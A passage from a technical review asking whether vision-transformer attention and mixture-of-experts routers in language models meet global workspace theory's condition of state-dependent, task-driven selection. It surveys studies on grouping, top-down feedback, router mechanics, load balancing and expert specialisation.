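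This is good evidence that the layers don't reproduce human salience, although averaging over all the channels could hide an item that stands out strongly in only a few. It is weaker evidence about top-down attention, because the experiments never changed the task while keeping the image the same. Mehrani and Tsotsos rule out top-down attention on the grounds that information flows one way through the architecture, so goals can't affect the result. That holds for an image classifier, which receives only an image and always has the same task. A language model receives its instruction as part of the input, so the argument would need more support to apply there. GWT-4 requires only that new input have some influence on selection, as it plainly does in a transformer, and not that salience match the human kind.

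In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) question the grouping claim. Two patches with similar vectors don't necessarily attend to each other, because a head multiplies one by its query matrix and the other by its key matrix before comparing them. A head could turn the vector for a wheel into a query that best matches the key for a road. Pan and colleagues therefore studied the product of the two matrices, using singular value decomposition to split it into pairs of directions. Each pair links a feature of the attending patch to a feature of the patches it attends to more strongly.

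In many of the vision transformers that Pan and colleagues examined, early layers attended more to similar tokens, as the grouping account predicts. Late layers attended more to dissimilar ones, especially in models trained to classify images, and Pan and colleagues describe these layers as adding context. Many of the pairs were easy to interpret, linking parts of one object, related objects, or a foreground and its background. Relaxation labelling therefore fairly describes only part of what these models do. But the pairs come from matrices fixed in training, so they resemble a learned habit of looking from wheels to roads. To show goal-directed attention, a researcher would have to find that the preference changes with the task.

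### How human is the grouping?

If early layers do group, do they group as people do? Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, had 72 students look at a dot at the centre of a photograph while a second dot flickered elsewhere. The students pressed a button to say whether both dots lay on the same object. They answered fastest when the dots were close together on one object and took longer when they were far apart on it. This fits the idea that attention starts at the first dot and spreads through the object.

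The researchers then simulated the spreading with an algorithm that started from the patch under the central dot and repeatedly added neighbouring patches whose vectors resembled those already in the region. The vectors came from transformers trained without labels (self-supervised training). The algorithm predicted people's reaction times better with these vectors than with vectors from convolutional networks. The transformer supplied the similarities between patches, but the algorithm supplied the starting point and the step-by-step spread, so attention in this model is a process that operates on the grouping.

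Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, used the same kind of human data to compare nine models. They trained a small network to judge, from the vectors at the two dots, whether the dots were on one object. Five of the nine show how much the training mattered:

| Model | Architecture | Training | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
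| DINOv3 | Transformer | Self-supervised | 91.9% |
| MAE | Transformer | Self-supervised | 80.7% |
| ImageNet-21K ViT | Transformer | With labels | 72.2% |
| DINOv3 ConvNext | Convolutional | Imitation of a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% |
| ImageNet-21K ConvNext | Convolutional | With labels | 67.4% |

The transformer trained on labels did much worse than a convolutional network trained to imitate DINOv3, so self-attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for good grouping of this kind. Across the nine models, the more alike the vectors within an object were, relative to those outside it, the better the model predicted human reaction times (a rank correlation of 0.95). Adeli and colleagues raised the accuracy of four of the weaker models by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points by training them to copy DINOv3's pattern of similarities.

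Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with people on four grouping tasks, such as picking the odd colour out of three or naming an object from its filled-in outline. On the outlines, 34 models were more accurate than people, but only four made errors on the same images as people as often as people do with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the human pattern. A model's rank on one task poorly predicted its rank on another, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. Among the image encoders, which only turn a picture into vectors, DINOv2 was the best at grouping colours but only middling at picking out the odd object by meaning.

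Both studies suggest that human-like grouping depends on training and task, and can't be inferred from self-attention alone. Athreya and Malladi measured only the models' answers, and the 2026 study by Adeli and colleagues measured vector similarity, so neither tested what the attention weights do. Even a perfect match with human grouping would not settle whether the models satisfy GWT-4, because grouping can occur regardless of what the viewer is trying to do.

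### A vision model with top-down feedback

*Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with the feature that Mehrani and Tsotsos found missing. The network has two pathways. The bottom-up pathway extracts features from the image, as an ordinary convolutional network does. The top-down pathway combines those features with a task signal and produces a map for each layer. The network then processes the image again, multiplying each layer's features by the map from the previous round. In the first round the maps are flat, so the network treats all parts of the image equally. Recurrent units at the top, where the two pathways meet, act as a working memory between rounds.

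This network passes the psychologists' test by design, because changing the prompt at the top changes what it selects from the same picture. Given a picture of several handwritten digits and a prompt naming one of them, it learned to pick out that digit. Its maps met the researchers' criterion for marking the target in 83% of test images, and in 92% when it searched for animals in more natural pictures.

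The feedback also reproduced the gain changes seen in neurons. Salehi and colleagues showed the network two curves and a cue for which one to follow. Units in its first layer responded more strongly to a curve when it was the target, as neurons do in the first visual area of monkeys doing a similar task. In a separate test with short bars, attention raised the responses of units in a later layer but did not change their preferred orientation or tuning width.

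The network also showed some human limitations. The researchers cued one location and then asked the network to detect a small rotation of a striped patch. With a single patch, it needed a rotation of about 7.9° to succeed half the time, and with seven distractors it needed 10.0°. With two patches, a correct cue lowered the threshold to 8.2°, and a cue to the wrong patch raised it to 10.1°. Salehi and colleagues compare the effect of the wrong cue to inattentional blindness, as when people counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit. The network's failure is much milder, since it only needed a rotation about two degrees larger.

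For GWT-4, the most relevant results are those in which what a network selects first guides what it selects next. In one task, an arrow surrounded by eight digits pointed to the digit that the network had to name. The network's map settled on the arrow and then moved to the digit, although the researchers had trained it for this task only on the digit's identity. In another, the network classified up to three digits one at a time and got 95% of them right. The researchers trained it with target maps as well as labels, but let it take the digits in any order. In a third, it had to classify faces by sex in photographs where most blonde people were women. It relied on hair colour in the first round, then suppressed the hair and used the face in the second.

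Salehi and colleagues needed a lot of supervision to produce these effects, including outlines of the target objects for several tasks. Their results also show only that feedback is enough to produce them. A transformer that received the cue as an extra token might produce some of them without feedback, because the cue could change the queries in later layers. In the network with feedback, successive rounds let a state that forms late in processing change how the early stages handle the same material, and its effects can then feed into the next choice. Whether successive layers could do the same is a separate question.

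Vaishnav's thesis presents GAMR, a model for visual reasoning puzzles. Its attention module weights the parts of an image, guided by an internally generated query. The model shifts its attention several times and stores what is relevant to the task in a memory. It generalised to new puzzles without further training. Its weighting step is close to ordinary self-attention, but the queries come from a state that persists from one shift to the next.

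## How does a mixture-of-experts router choose its experts?

An attention head determines which positions in a text to read from. A mixture-of-experts router comes after the attention heads, in the second half of a transformer layer, and determines which parts of the network to run. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and the router picks a few of them for each token.

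### More parameters at the same cost

Engineers adopted this design to save computation. How much a network can learn depends on its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token, so ten times the parameters requires roughly ten times the computation. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) avoided this increase by building layers of up to thousands of experts and running only a handful of them for each word.

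One experiment held computation at about 8 million multiplications and additions per word. The smallest model ran all four of its experts for every word and predicted text about as well as ordinary models that used the same amount of computation. The largest had 4,096 experts with about a million parameters each, but still ran only four per word. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 24% lower.

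The basic idea goes back to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. In early versions the mixture was the whole model, but Shazeer and colleagues placed a mixture between two recurrent layers. The translation model GShard reached 600 billion parameters with mixture-of-experts layers in 2020, according to *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025). Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (*Switch Transformers*, 2021) simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert, and built models with up to a trillion parameters. On the same hardware, one of their smaller models reached a set level of prediction quality in about 63 hours, compared with 131 for an ordinary model.

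Some of today's largest models have hundreds of experts in each layer and run fewer than 2% of them for each token. The table compares Mixtral with two models from 2026. Mixtral's parameter counts come from Mu and Lin (2025), *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*, and the figures for the other two come from their developers' reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Experts per layer | Experts chosen per token |
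|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 |

The two newer models also have shared experts, which process every token without involving the router.

### From scores to mixing weights

The router is usually a single learned matrix W with one row for each expert. Multiplying W by the token's vector x gives one score per expert:

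h(x) = W x

Each score is the dot product of the token's vector and an expert's row, much as an attention head matches a query with a key. A head computes its keys from the text, but an expert's row is fixed after training. So if a router chooses differently on two occasions, the token's vector must differ. By the time it reaches the router, that vector includes what the attention heads in this layer and earlier ones have added.

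In the 2017 design, the router keeps the k highest scores and applies a softmax to them to get the mixing weights. The chosen experts process the token's vector, and the layer adds up their outputs using those weights.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for some token, and k is 2. The router keeps A and B, so C and D do not run. Raising e to the power of the two remaining scores gives 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 10.11, gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If A's output is (10, 0) and B's is (0, 10), the layer adds (7.3, 2.7) to the residual stream.

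Other models calculate the weights differently. Fedus and colleagues apply the softmax to all four scores before choosing, which gives A a weight of 0.61 and B 0.22. Their model uses one expert per token, so it would run only A and multiply the output by 0.61. Kimi K3 uses a sigmoid, which converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The model then divides the chosen experts' numbers by their total, according to *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes fast software for running these layers. In the example, A and B would get 0.88 and 0.73, for final weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

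The cut-off makes routing more abrupt than attention. A softmax over positions gives every position some weight, but an expert outside the top k gets none. If C's score rose from 0.5 to 1.1, C would enter the top k with a weight of 0.29, and B's weight would drop from 0.27 to 0. This change is all-or-none, like ignition, but nothing in the layer amplifies or sustains the chosen expert's activity.

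A router can also choose among attention heads. Mu and Lin describe models that score the heads for each token and run only the highest-scoring few, so the heads compete with one another. In most large language models, however, the router chooses only among feed-forward experts.

Training adjusts the router and the experts together to better predict the next token. If giving A more weight would have improved a prediction, training adjusts the router's matrix to score A higher for similar vectors. It also adjusts A, but not D, which didn't run.

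### Load balancing

Shazeer and colleagues noticed that a router trained this way tends to keep giving large weights to the same few experts. The experts it selects early get more training, which makes them better choices, so the router uses them even more. To counter this, the researchers added random noise to the scores during training and penalised the model for using its experts unequally.

Fedus and colleagues simplified the penalty to

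α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gave that expert before choosing. If a layer uses four experts equally, each f and each P is 0.25, so N times the sum is 4 × 4 × 0.0625 = 1. If one expert gets every token and all the weight, it is 4. They set α to 0.01 so that the penalty would not overwhelm the aim of predicting text.

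They also limited how many tokens each expert could process per batch. With 1,600 tokens in a batch, four experts and 25% spare capacity, each expert can take 500 tokens. A token sent to a full expert skips the layer and keeps its vector unchanged. This typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens, but a token could miss its best expert because of the other texts in the batch.

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 rely mainly on a correction for each expert, a number the router adds to that expert's score before choosing. During training, engineers set these corrections so that the router is less likely to choose overused experts and more likely to choose underused ones. According to Kimi's announcement (2026), its method calculates the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores.

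In the four-expert example, the sigmoid gives A 0.88, B 0.73 and C 0.62. Suppose B has a correction of −0.10 because it has been busy, while C has one of +0.05. B's score becomes 0.63 and C's 0.67, so the router picks A and C. Li and colleagues' account of Kimi K3 shows that the correction affects only which experts the router picks. The model computes the mixing weights from the uncorrected numbers, which would give A 0.59 and C 0.41. Li and colleagues' software applies the correction when the model is generating text, so balancing still affects the choice of experts after training.

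The router chooses C here although the token matched B better, because tokens in other texts used B too much during training. Mu and Lin say that balancing helps learning, because uneven use leaves some experts undertrained and makes others handle conflicting material. Balancing also helps with hardware limits. Kimi balances its experts partly because an uneven load would slow down training spread over many machines. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another hardware constraint in DeepSeek-V2, which restricted each token to experts on a few devices to limit traffic between devices.

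None of these reasons involves a goal, and some may work against one. Zhang and colleagues warn that enforcing balance can make experts less specialised or routing less accurate. DeepSeek-V4's training also penalised extreme imbalance within a single text. This would discourage a model from relying on a few legal experts throughout a long legal document, though only slightly, because the penalty's weight was 0.0001.

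The token's vector still matters. If the token had scored 2.0 for B, B would have stayed ahead of C despite its correction. But because of balancing, we can't conclude from an expert's activity alone that the router chose it because of the token's content.

### Routing by token, text or task

Most large language models route each token separately, so two neighbouring words can go to entirely different experts, and each word goes to a new set in the next layer. DeepSeek-V4 has an extreme version of this in its first three layers, which choose experts by applying a hash function, a fixed rule that turns one number into another, to the token's number in the vocabulary. The choice depends only on the token, not on the system's state, so "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or money, and whatever the user has asked for.

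A router could also choose one set of experts for a whole text, for example from the average of its tokens' vectors. The early mixtures, which were whole models, likewise made one choice per input. Choosing once would give the system a single selection at a time, as the theory describes, but a model that writes text would have to choose its experts before generating that text.

A router can also use a label for the task, such as the language to translate into. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites work on this task-level routing, which aims to make models more efficient to run. If all the tokens in a job use the same experts, the computer doesn't have to load the others. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites DEMix layers, which separate experts by the domain of the text, such as medicine or news.

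A router given a task label would pass the psychologists' test by design, since changing the label while keeping the text fixed changes the experts. It still fits state-dependent attention (GWT-4) poorly, because the label comes from outside the network and stays the same until the task ends, so the router can't change its choice in response to the experts' outputs. A per-token router can respond to intermediate results, because its input changes from layer to layer, but its choices will keep reflecting the task only if the token vectors carry information about it.

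### A workspace calling on specialists?

People compare a router to a global workspace because the residual stream looks like a shared store, the experts look like specialists, and the router looks like the mechanism that selects among them. The selected experts' outputs are added to the stream, and the next router uses the updated stream to select other experts. This resembles the way the dinner planner looks in the fridge, then searches memory, then imagines a dish.

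But in global workspace theory, modules work in parallel and their results then compete to enter the workspace. A router chooses experts before any of them has computed anything, so it can pass over the expert whose output would have been most useful. Routing is therefore more like querying particular modules than admitting results to a workspace. It also differs from global broadcast (GWT-3), which requires the workspace's contents to reach every module. Kimi K3 sends each token's vector to only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer.

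The experts also belong to separate layers, and each router can choose only from those in its own layer. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) counts 256 experts in Mixtral, eight in each of 32 layers. According to Kimi K3's model card, all but one of the model's 93 layers have experts, for a total of about 82,000. A planner built this way could search memory once, but a second search during the same pass would need another memory in a later layer.

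A router also does not receive its experts' outputs, so it never makes a second choice in response to them. The outputs go to the next layer, where a different router uses them, along with everything else in the vector, to choose among that layer's own experts. Later choices can therefore depend on earlier results, which is the strongest similarity to top-down attention.

Shazeer and colleagues considered a design that would come closer to top-down attention. They suspected that a mixture of experts might be more powerful inside a recurrent network, because the experts' output for one word would affect the router's input for the next. They did not use this design because it would have been slow to train. Their layer processed all the words of a text together in one large batch, which is impossible if each word has to wait for the one before. A mixture of experts could include feedback to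 the router, but it would lose some of the efficiency that led engineers to use experts.

Like an attention head, a router makes a separate choice for each token. No part of the model combines these choices into one decision about which experts the whole system should use.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues that mixture-of-experts models have the specialisation that global workspace theory requires but lack the workspace. Its reasons are that the experts share one representational space, that there is no limited store that one content enters, and that nothing broadcasts that content back to the modules. The first reason is weak because, as Butlin and colleagues note, a workspace needs a common format that all its modules can use.

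The second point needs some qualification for Kimi K3, which has a narrow channel around its experts. According to Li and colleagues, the layer compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the routed experts process it, then adds the 16 outputs into one vector of 3,584 numbers and expands it to full size. The experts could supply far more than this channel can hold. But each token has its own channel in each layer, and the channel's output goes only to that token's position in the stream. The third point, the lack of broadcast, is the most serious.

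### Are experts modules?

A system could have modules without having a workspace, so the experts might still meet the first condition, GWT-1. They run in parallel, often on different machines. Engineers train them together without assigning them tasks in advance, but this alone does not disqualify them, because GWT-1 allows modules to specialize during training.

The experts also have to be specialised. Shazeer and colleagues found that experts tended to specialise by syntax and meaning. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in one layer of a Qwen3 model that respond to digits or to scientific terms.

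But good predictions don't guarantee that each expert has a distinct job. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that when experts give similar answers in the cases where they run together, errors in their functions and weights can partly cancel out in the mixture. Suppose a router always picks experts A and B together with equal weights. Adding 1 to every output of A and subtracting 1 from every output of B would leave the mixture and the model's predictions unchanged, though we would describe the two experts differently.

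An expert is also much simpler than the specialists Baars had in mind. It is a small feed-forward network that processes one position's vector at a time, without access to the others. Parsing a sentence requires comparing words, which only the attention heads can do. A more plausible module would be a group of heads and experts in several layers that work together on one kind of task. GWT-1 allows this, since it doesn't require each module to have its own dedicated components. In that case, routers would help determine how each module does its work, but something else would determine which modules are used.

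## Does routing follow the token, the context or the task?

A router's choice can reflect the task only if the token's vector carries information about the task. Researchers have looked for signs of this by recording which experts a model uses for different words, texts and requests. Some have also forced a model to use particular experts, or stopped it from using them.

These experiments bear on three claims. Suppose a model uses one set of experts for programming questions and another for stories. The weakest claim is that routes correlate with the task, so that you could guess the task from the experts alone. This could be true just because programs contain many equals signs and stories contain few. A stronger claim is that the model's representation of the task causes the route. If so, changing the request while keeping the text the same would change the experts, which is the same test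 psychologists use on people. A further claim is that the route serves the task, meaning that the chosen experts do the job better than others would. The task could cause the route without the route serving the task, just as arithmetic often makes people frown but frowning doesn't help them add.

State-dependent attention (GWT-4) requires at least the causal claim to be true, because it concerns what selection depends on. The second half of GWT-4, querying modules in succession to carry out complex tasks, also requires the selections to be useful.

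### Early evidence for the token

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a family of mixture-of-experts models and examined how the experts specialised. Their main model had 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and used two per token. Tokens from books, code, encyclopaedia articles and web pages spread almost evenly over the experts, and so did tokens from four programming languages. Routing differed more between human languages, though Japanese and Korean, for example, both favoured expert 14. Conversations about maths also had a recognisable routing pattern.

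The clearest pattern came from individual tokens. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". The router tended to send "have", "has" and "had" to one expert, and "can", "will" and "would" to another. This also accounts for the maths conversations, because the expert they used most tended to receive the equals sign and the line break, which are common in maths and code. Xue and colleagues called this context-independent specialisation. Their trained router behaved much like the fixed rule in DeepSeek-V4's first three layers, which uses only the token's number in the vocabulary. Copies of the model saved at different stages of training routed tokens in nearly the same way, even after the researchers changed the mix of training text.

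DeepSeek-MoE showed the same pattern, but Mixtral did not. Xue and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's developers probably started from an ordinary model that had already learned a good deal about meaning. Xue and colleagues' own model had not learned much, scoring about 26% on the MMLU exam, where random guessing gives 25%. When a model represents little of a text's meaning, its router has little information beyond the token itself.

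Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, looked for expert specialisation by part of speech. They ran 5,000 English sentences through six models, recorded which experts each token used in every layer, and trained a small network to predict the token's part of speech from those experts alone. Accuracy ranged from 75% for OLMoE to 89% for Phi-3.5-MoE.

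The paths therefore contain a lot of grammatical information, but this doesn't show that the routers use context. Guessing each word's most common part of speech, without looking at the sentence, was right 91% of the time, so a router that followed only the token could have produced paths this informative.

### The same word in different contexts

A better way to separate the effect of a token from that of its context is to keep the word and change the text around it. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, in either the same sense or different senses. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models to define the word in each context, and counted the experts that both runs used. In all three models, the two runs shared fewer experts when the senses differed. This difference was largest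 in the middle layers and increased with model size.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, report that 86% of the experts their model used for "bank" differed between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The model chose four experts for the word in each phrase, and one was the same, so six of the seven distinct experts were used in only one phrase. The figure comes from this single pair of phrases.

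The model was also unusual in having only about 80 million parameters, compared with billions or trillions in commercial models, and much simpler experts than standard ones. Its router compressed the token's vector and a stored vector for each expert to 64 numbers, then compared their directions. It chose experts three times within a layer, using the updated vector each time, so unlike a standard router it could respond to the results of its earlier choices. But Ternovtsii and Bilak found that the successive rounds mostly pushed the vector further in the same direction.

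Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, examined a standard router in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers of 128 experts. They followed 500 colons through the network, some introducing a list, some separating hours from minutes, and some marking a variable's type in code. The three kinds followed visibly different paths, although the token was the same.

A router has one row of numbers for each expert, so a router with 128 experts responds to at most 128 directions in the token's vector. Anything outside those directions cannot affect the choice of expert. Ye and colleagues also split the vector into the part that affects routing and the part that doesn't, in six models. In the middle layers, information about the token's identity, language and position lay almost entirely in the part that doesn't affect routing. This information affected routing more in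 the earliest and final layers.

The paths through GPT-OSS-20B's middle layers grouped tokens by meaning. For example, "overseas" shared a path with Chinese words for the same idea. Ye and colleagues also grouped tokens by each part of the vector separately and drew ten tokens from each group. The ten included 4.3 different tokens on average when the groups were based on the part that affects routing, but only 1.1 when they were based on the other part, so those samples were mostly repeats of one token. This is close to the opposite of what Xue and colleagues found in their model.

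### How both findings can hold

The router only multiplies and adds, so each expert's score is the sum of a contribution from the token itself and a contribution from the context, which attention heads have added to the token's vector. Suppose the token "bank" contributes 3 to expert A's score and 2 to expert B's. If a financial context adds 0.5 to B's score, the token still goes to A, as it would in a text about rivers. If the context adds 2, the token goes to B. Routing can therefore follow the token or the context, depending on how much the context contributes.

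Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its vectors, not from the router. They proved that tokens with similar vectors must get similar expert scores, and confirmed this in five models. A token's vector depends mainly on the token itself in early layers, and more on the context in later ones. When they put the word "apple" in an everyday text and in one about programming, GPT-OSS-20B used largely the same experts for both in the first layer, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. They attribute the result of Xue and colleagues to insufficient training. That fits the low exam score, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-MoE showed the same pattern.

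Information about a task can reach the router in the same way. If an instruction precedes a passage, attention heads can copy information about the instruction to the passage's tokens. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* proves that one layer is enough for this in a simplified language. Every sentence in the language fills a template, such as "… is in …" or "… is spoken widely in …", with a pair of terms from a list. One attention head gathers the template's words and another gathers the subject, such as "Paris" or "Hindi". The router responds only to the template and sends the token to an expert that stores the facts for that kind of question.

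The proof shows that such a model can exist, but training might not produce it. The paper's experiments used small one-layer models and facts from a public database, grouped into up to 50 kinds of question. Models trained only to predict the text developed no clear match between experts and kinds of question, and adding a load-balancing penalty didn't change this. A clear match appeared only with an added training signal that specified which expert the router should use for each kind. The models were about equally accurate in all three cases, so routing by task wasn't needed for good predictions in these models.

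### Identifying the task from the route

Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, tested whether the task can be identified from which experts are active in a full language model. He gave OLMoE 80 prompts, 20 each for code, maths, stories and factual questions, and counted how often each of the 64 experts in each of the 16 layers was active. A simple classifier identified the category from these counts with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

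This shows only a correlation, as Avinash acknowledges. Prompts about code and prompts about stories use different words, so routing by token alone could have distinguished them. The differences between categories were greatest in the deeper layers, peaking around layer 13, which suggests that context played some part. But the contexts of story and code requests also differ in many ways besides the task.

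Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, held the token constant and compared the experts a model used each time it produced that token. They had Qwen models solve competition maths problems many times and recorded the set of experts in use when the model produced the token that ends its answer. Across ten problems, fewer than 5% of these sets' closest matches came from a different problem. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, they compared the experts in use at the marker that introduces the final answer, with reasoning set to low, medium or high. Fewer than 1% of the closest matches came from a different setting.

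The reasoning setting resembles an instruction, so this comes closer to the psychologists' test, but it still differs in two ways. First, a language model produces each token while processing the one before it, so fixing the token it produces doesn't always fix the token the router is handling. Second, by the time the model reaches its final answer, it has written its reasoning, which will usually be much longer on the high setting than on the low one. The experts might differ because of the setting or because of that text. The result is strong evidence that routes carry information beyond the current token, but it is still a correlation.

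Chen and colleagues also used this information to choose among 64 responses to each problem. They picked the response whose routing, at the start of its final answer, was most similar to that of the others. This method answered 73.9% of maths and science questions correctly, about the same as the 73.6% from choosing the most common answer. Routing at that point therefore reflects the answer the model is about to give, whether or not it is correct.

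In contrast, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that models used the same experts for almost every subject. They sorted MMLU's questions into nine areas, such as physics, the humanities, and law and business, and ran them through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For any two areas, an average of about 87% of the experts that ranked near the top for either one ranked near the top for both. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the total routing weight. These experts often handled words such as "the", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to a varying set of other experts.

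This is good evidence against the idea that a model has a physics expert and a law expert. It is weaker evidence about tasks. Every MMLU question is multiple-choice, so a router that followed the task would also have used the same experts throughout. The result is also compatible with Avinash's, although both studies used OLMoE. In one of OLMoE's middle layers, the committee received about 30% of the weight, so the other 70% could vary with the kind of prompt.

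### Changing only the request

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick came closer to changing the task alone. They gave Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, pairs of requests that differed in one respect. One pair asked the model to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. Another asked it to solve competition problems in different languages. For each pair, they compared how often the model used each expert, both while processing the prompt and while writing its answer.

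Expert use was nearly identical throughout the prompt. During the answer, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and which would happen could not be predicted from the prompt. The similarity during the prompt is only weak evidence that an instruction has little effect on how the model routes the text it is given. The comparison pooled all the prompt's tokens, most of which were probably the same in both versions, so a change at a few of them could disappear in the total. Also, if the instruction comes after the problem, the mask prevents it from affecting the problem's tokens. The divergence during the answer is hard to interpret because answers in two languages contain different words.

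A stricter test would put different instructions before the same passage and compare the experts chosen for each token of the passage. If the experts differed more between instructions than between two wordings of the same instruction, the instruction's meaning would be affecting the route.

Other results from the same paper suggest that routes follow the details of a text more than the problem it addresses. The researchers took solutions that 60 AI models had written to 30 maths competition problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different authors shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same author.

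Routing in late layers can also be unaffected by the content of a prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon used the same experts in the last layers, and their routes diverged only once the model began to answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think this is because the model opens its answers in a fixed way, which would mean that late routing reflects the text the model is about to write. Late routing could still depend on the task, since the task affects what the model writes, but this dependence would not show up while the model is processing the question.

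### Switching experts on and off

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, intervened on the router of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the three kinds of colon that Ye and colleagues had studied. They identified the experts used most for colons in clock times, and added a fixed bonus to those experts' scores whenever the model processed a colon in computer code and wrote the text after it. The router still chose the other seven experts in each layer. With the bonus, the model mostly wrote strings of digits where it would normally write the name of a type, such as "int".

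| Tokens the researchers steered towards the clock-time experts | Share of digits in the next 12 tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| The first only | 0.21 |
| The first four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |
| All, but towards randomly chosen experts | 0.02 |

Steering the first four tokens had most of the effect, because once the model has written some digits, it tends to write more. The result was different for topics. Athmaram and colleagues identified the experts that Chinese religious words use most and steered neutral English sentences towards them. English religious words became about seven times as likely as with steering towards random experts, but their combined probability as the next word was still below 1%, and the model's text hardly changed. Of the nine topics, only religion and money responded strongly.

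These experiments show that the choice of experts can affect the output, but the researchers made that choice, so the experiments don't show that the model's representation of a task causes it. They are also weak evidence that the model's own routing serves the task, because the bonus gave the favoured expert about 96% of the mixing weight, whereas the top expert normally gets about 42%. At a weight of 42%, the religion experts still made religious words more than three times as likely as in the unsteered model. At 12.5%, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared.

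Athmaram and colleagues also describe earlier work by Fayyaz and others, who compared safe and unsafe prompts to find experts linked to a behaviour, then promoted or suppressed those experts to make a model's answers more or less safe. This also shows that experts influence behaviour when researchers select them.

To test whether a route matters for a particular task, researchers have to remove experts that the router chose by itself. If it does, performance on that task should fall more than when they remove other active experts. Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert in one layer while the model completed sentences about religion and about clock times, and found no reliable difference. They suggest removing whole paths next, because the model may compensate for the loss of a single expert.

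Ternovtsii and Bilak did find selective effects in their small model. Blocking a single expert associated with time made words like "before" and "after" 34% less likely in sentences that called for them, and blocking one associated with places made place names 23% less likely. Blocking randomly chosen experts had no effect, but this is a weak comparison because the model used very few of the 1,024 experts in each layer at a time, so a random expert would rarely have been active. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them for the test sentences.

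Removing the standing committee does far more damage. When Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed its members in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, and the model often gave no answer. The model clearly relies on these experts, but it uses them for every subject, so this is evidence that they are generally useful. The researchers did not compare the damage with that from removing an equally active set of other experts.

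Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed the less-used experts instead. In each of GPT-OSS-20B's last two layers, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that the model used most on one short paragraph. The model's predictions got less than 10% worse on ordinary prompts but much worse on answers, so experts it had barely used on the paragraph mattered for answering. This is the best sign in these experiments that a large model's routes serve what it is doing at the time, though the experiment compares only processing a prompt with answering one, not one goal with another.

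Good performance also seems to depend little on how a router chooses experts. Olson and colleagues cite studies in which random routing did about as well as learned routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak report that five different routing designs led to equally good predictions in their small models. Experts can adapt during training to whatever tokens they receive, so an expert can become important to a model even if the rule that selects it has little to do with the task.

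## How can an instruction in the context change what attention heads select?

An instruction can influence an attention head in the same way it can influence a router. Heads in early layers copy information about the instruction into the vectors at later positions, and a head in a later layer computes its queries from those vectors. The later head may then put most of its weight on a different word than it would have without the instruction.

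### Query composition

Elhage and colleagues call this query composition, because one head's output becomes part of another head's query. An earlier head's output can also enter a later head's keys, which is how the induction head finds "Dalloway". If it enters the later head's values, it affects only what that head copies.

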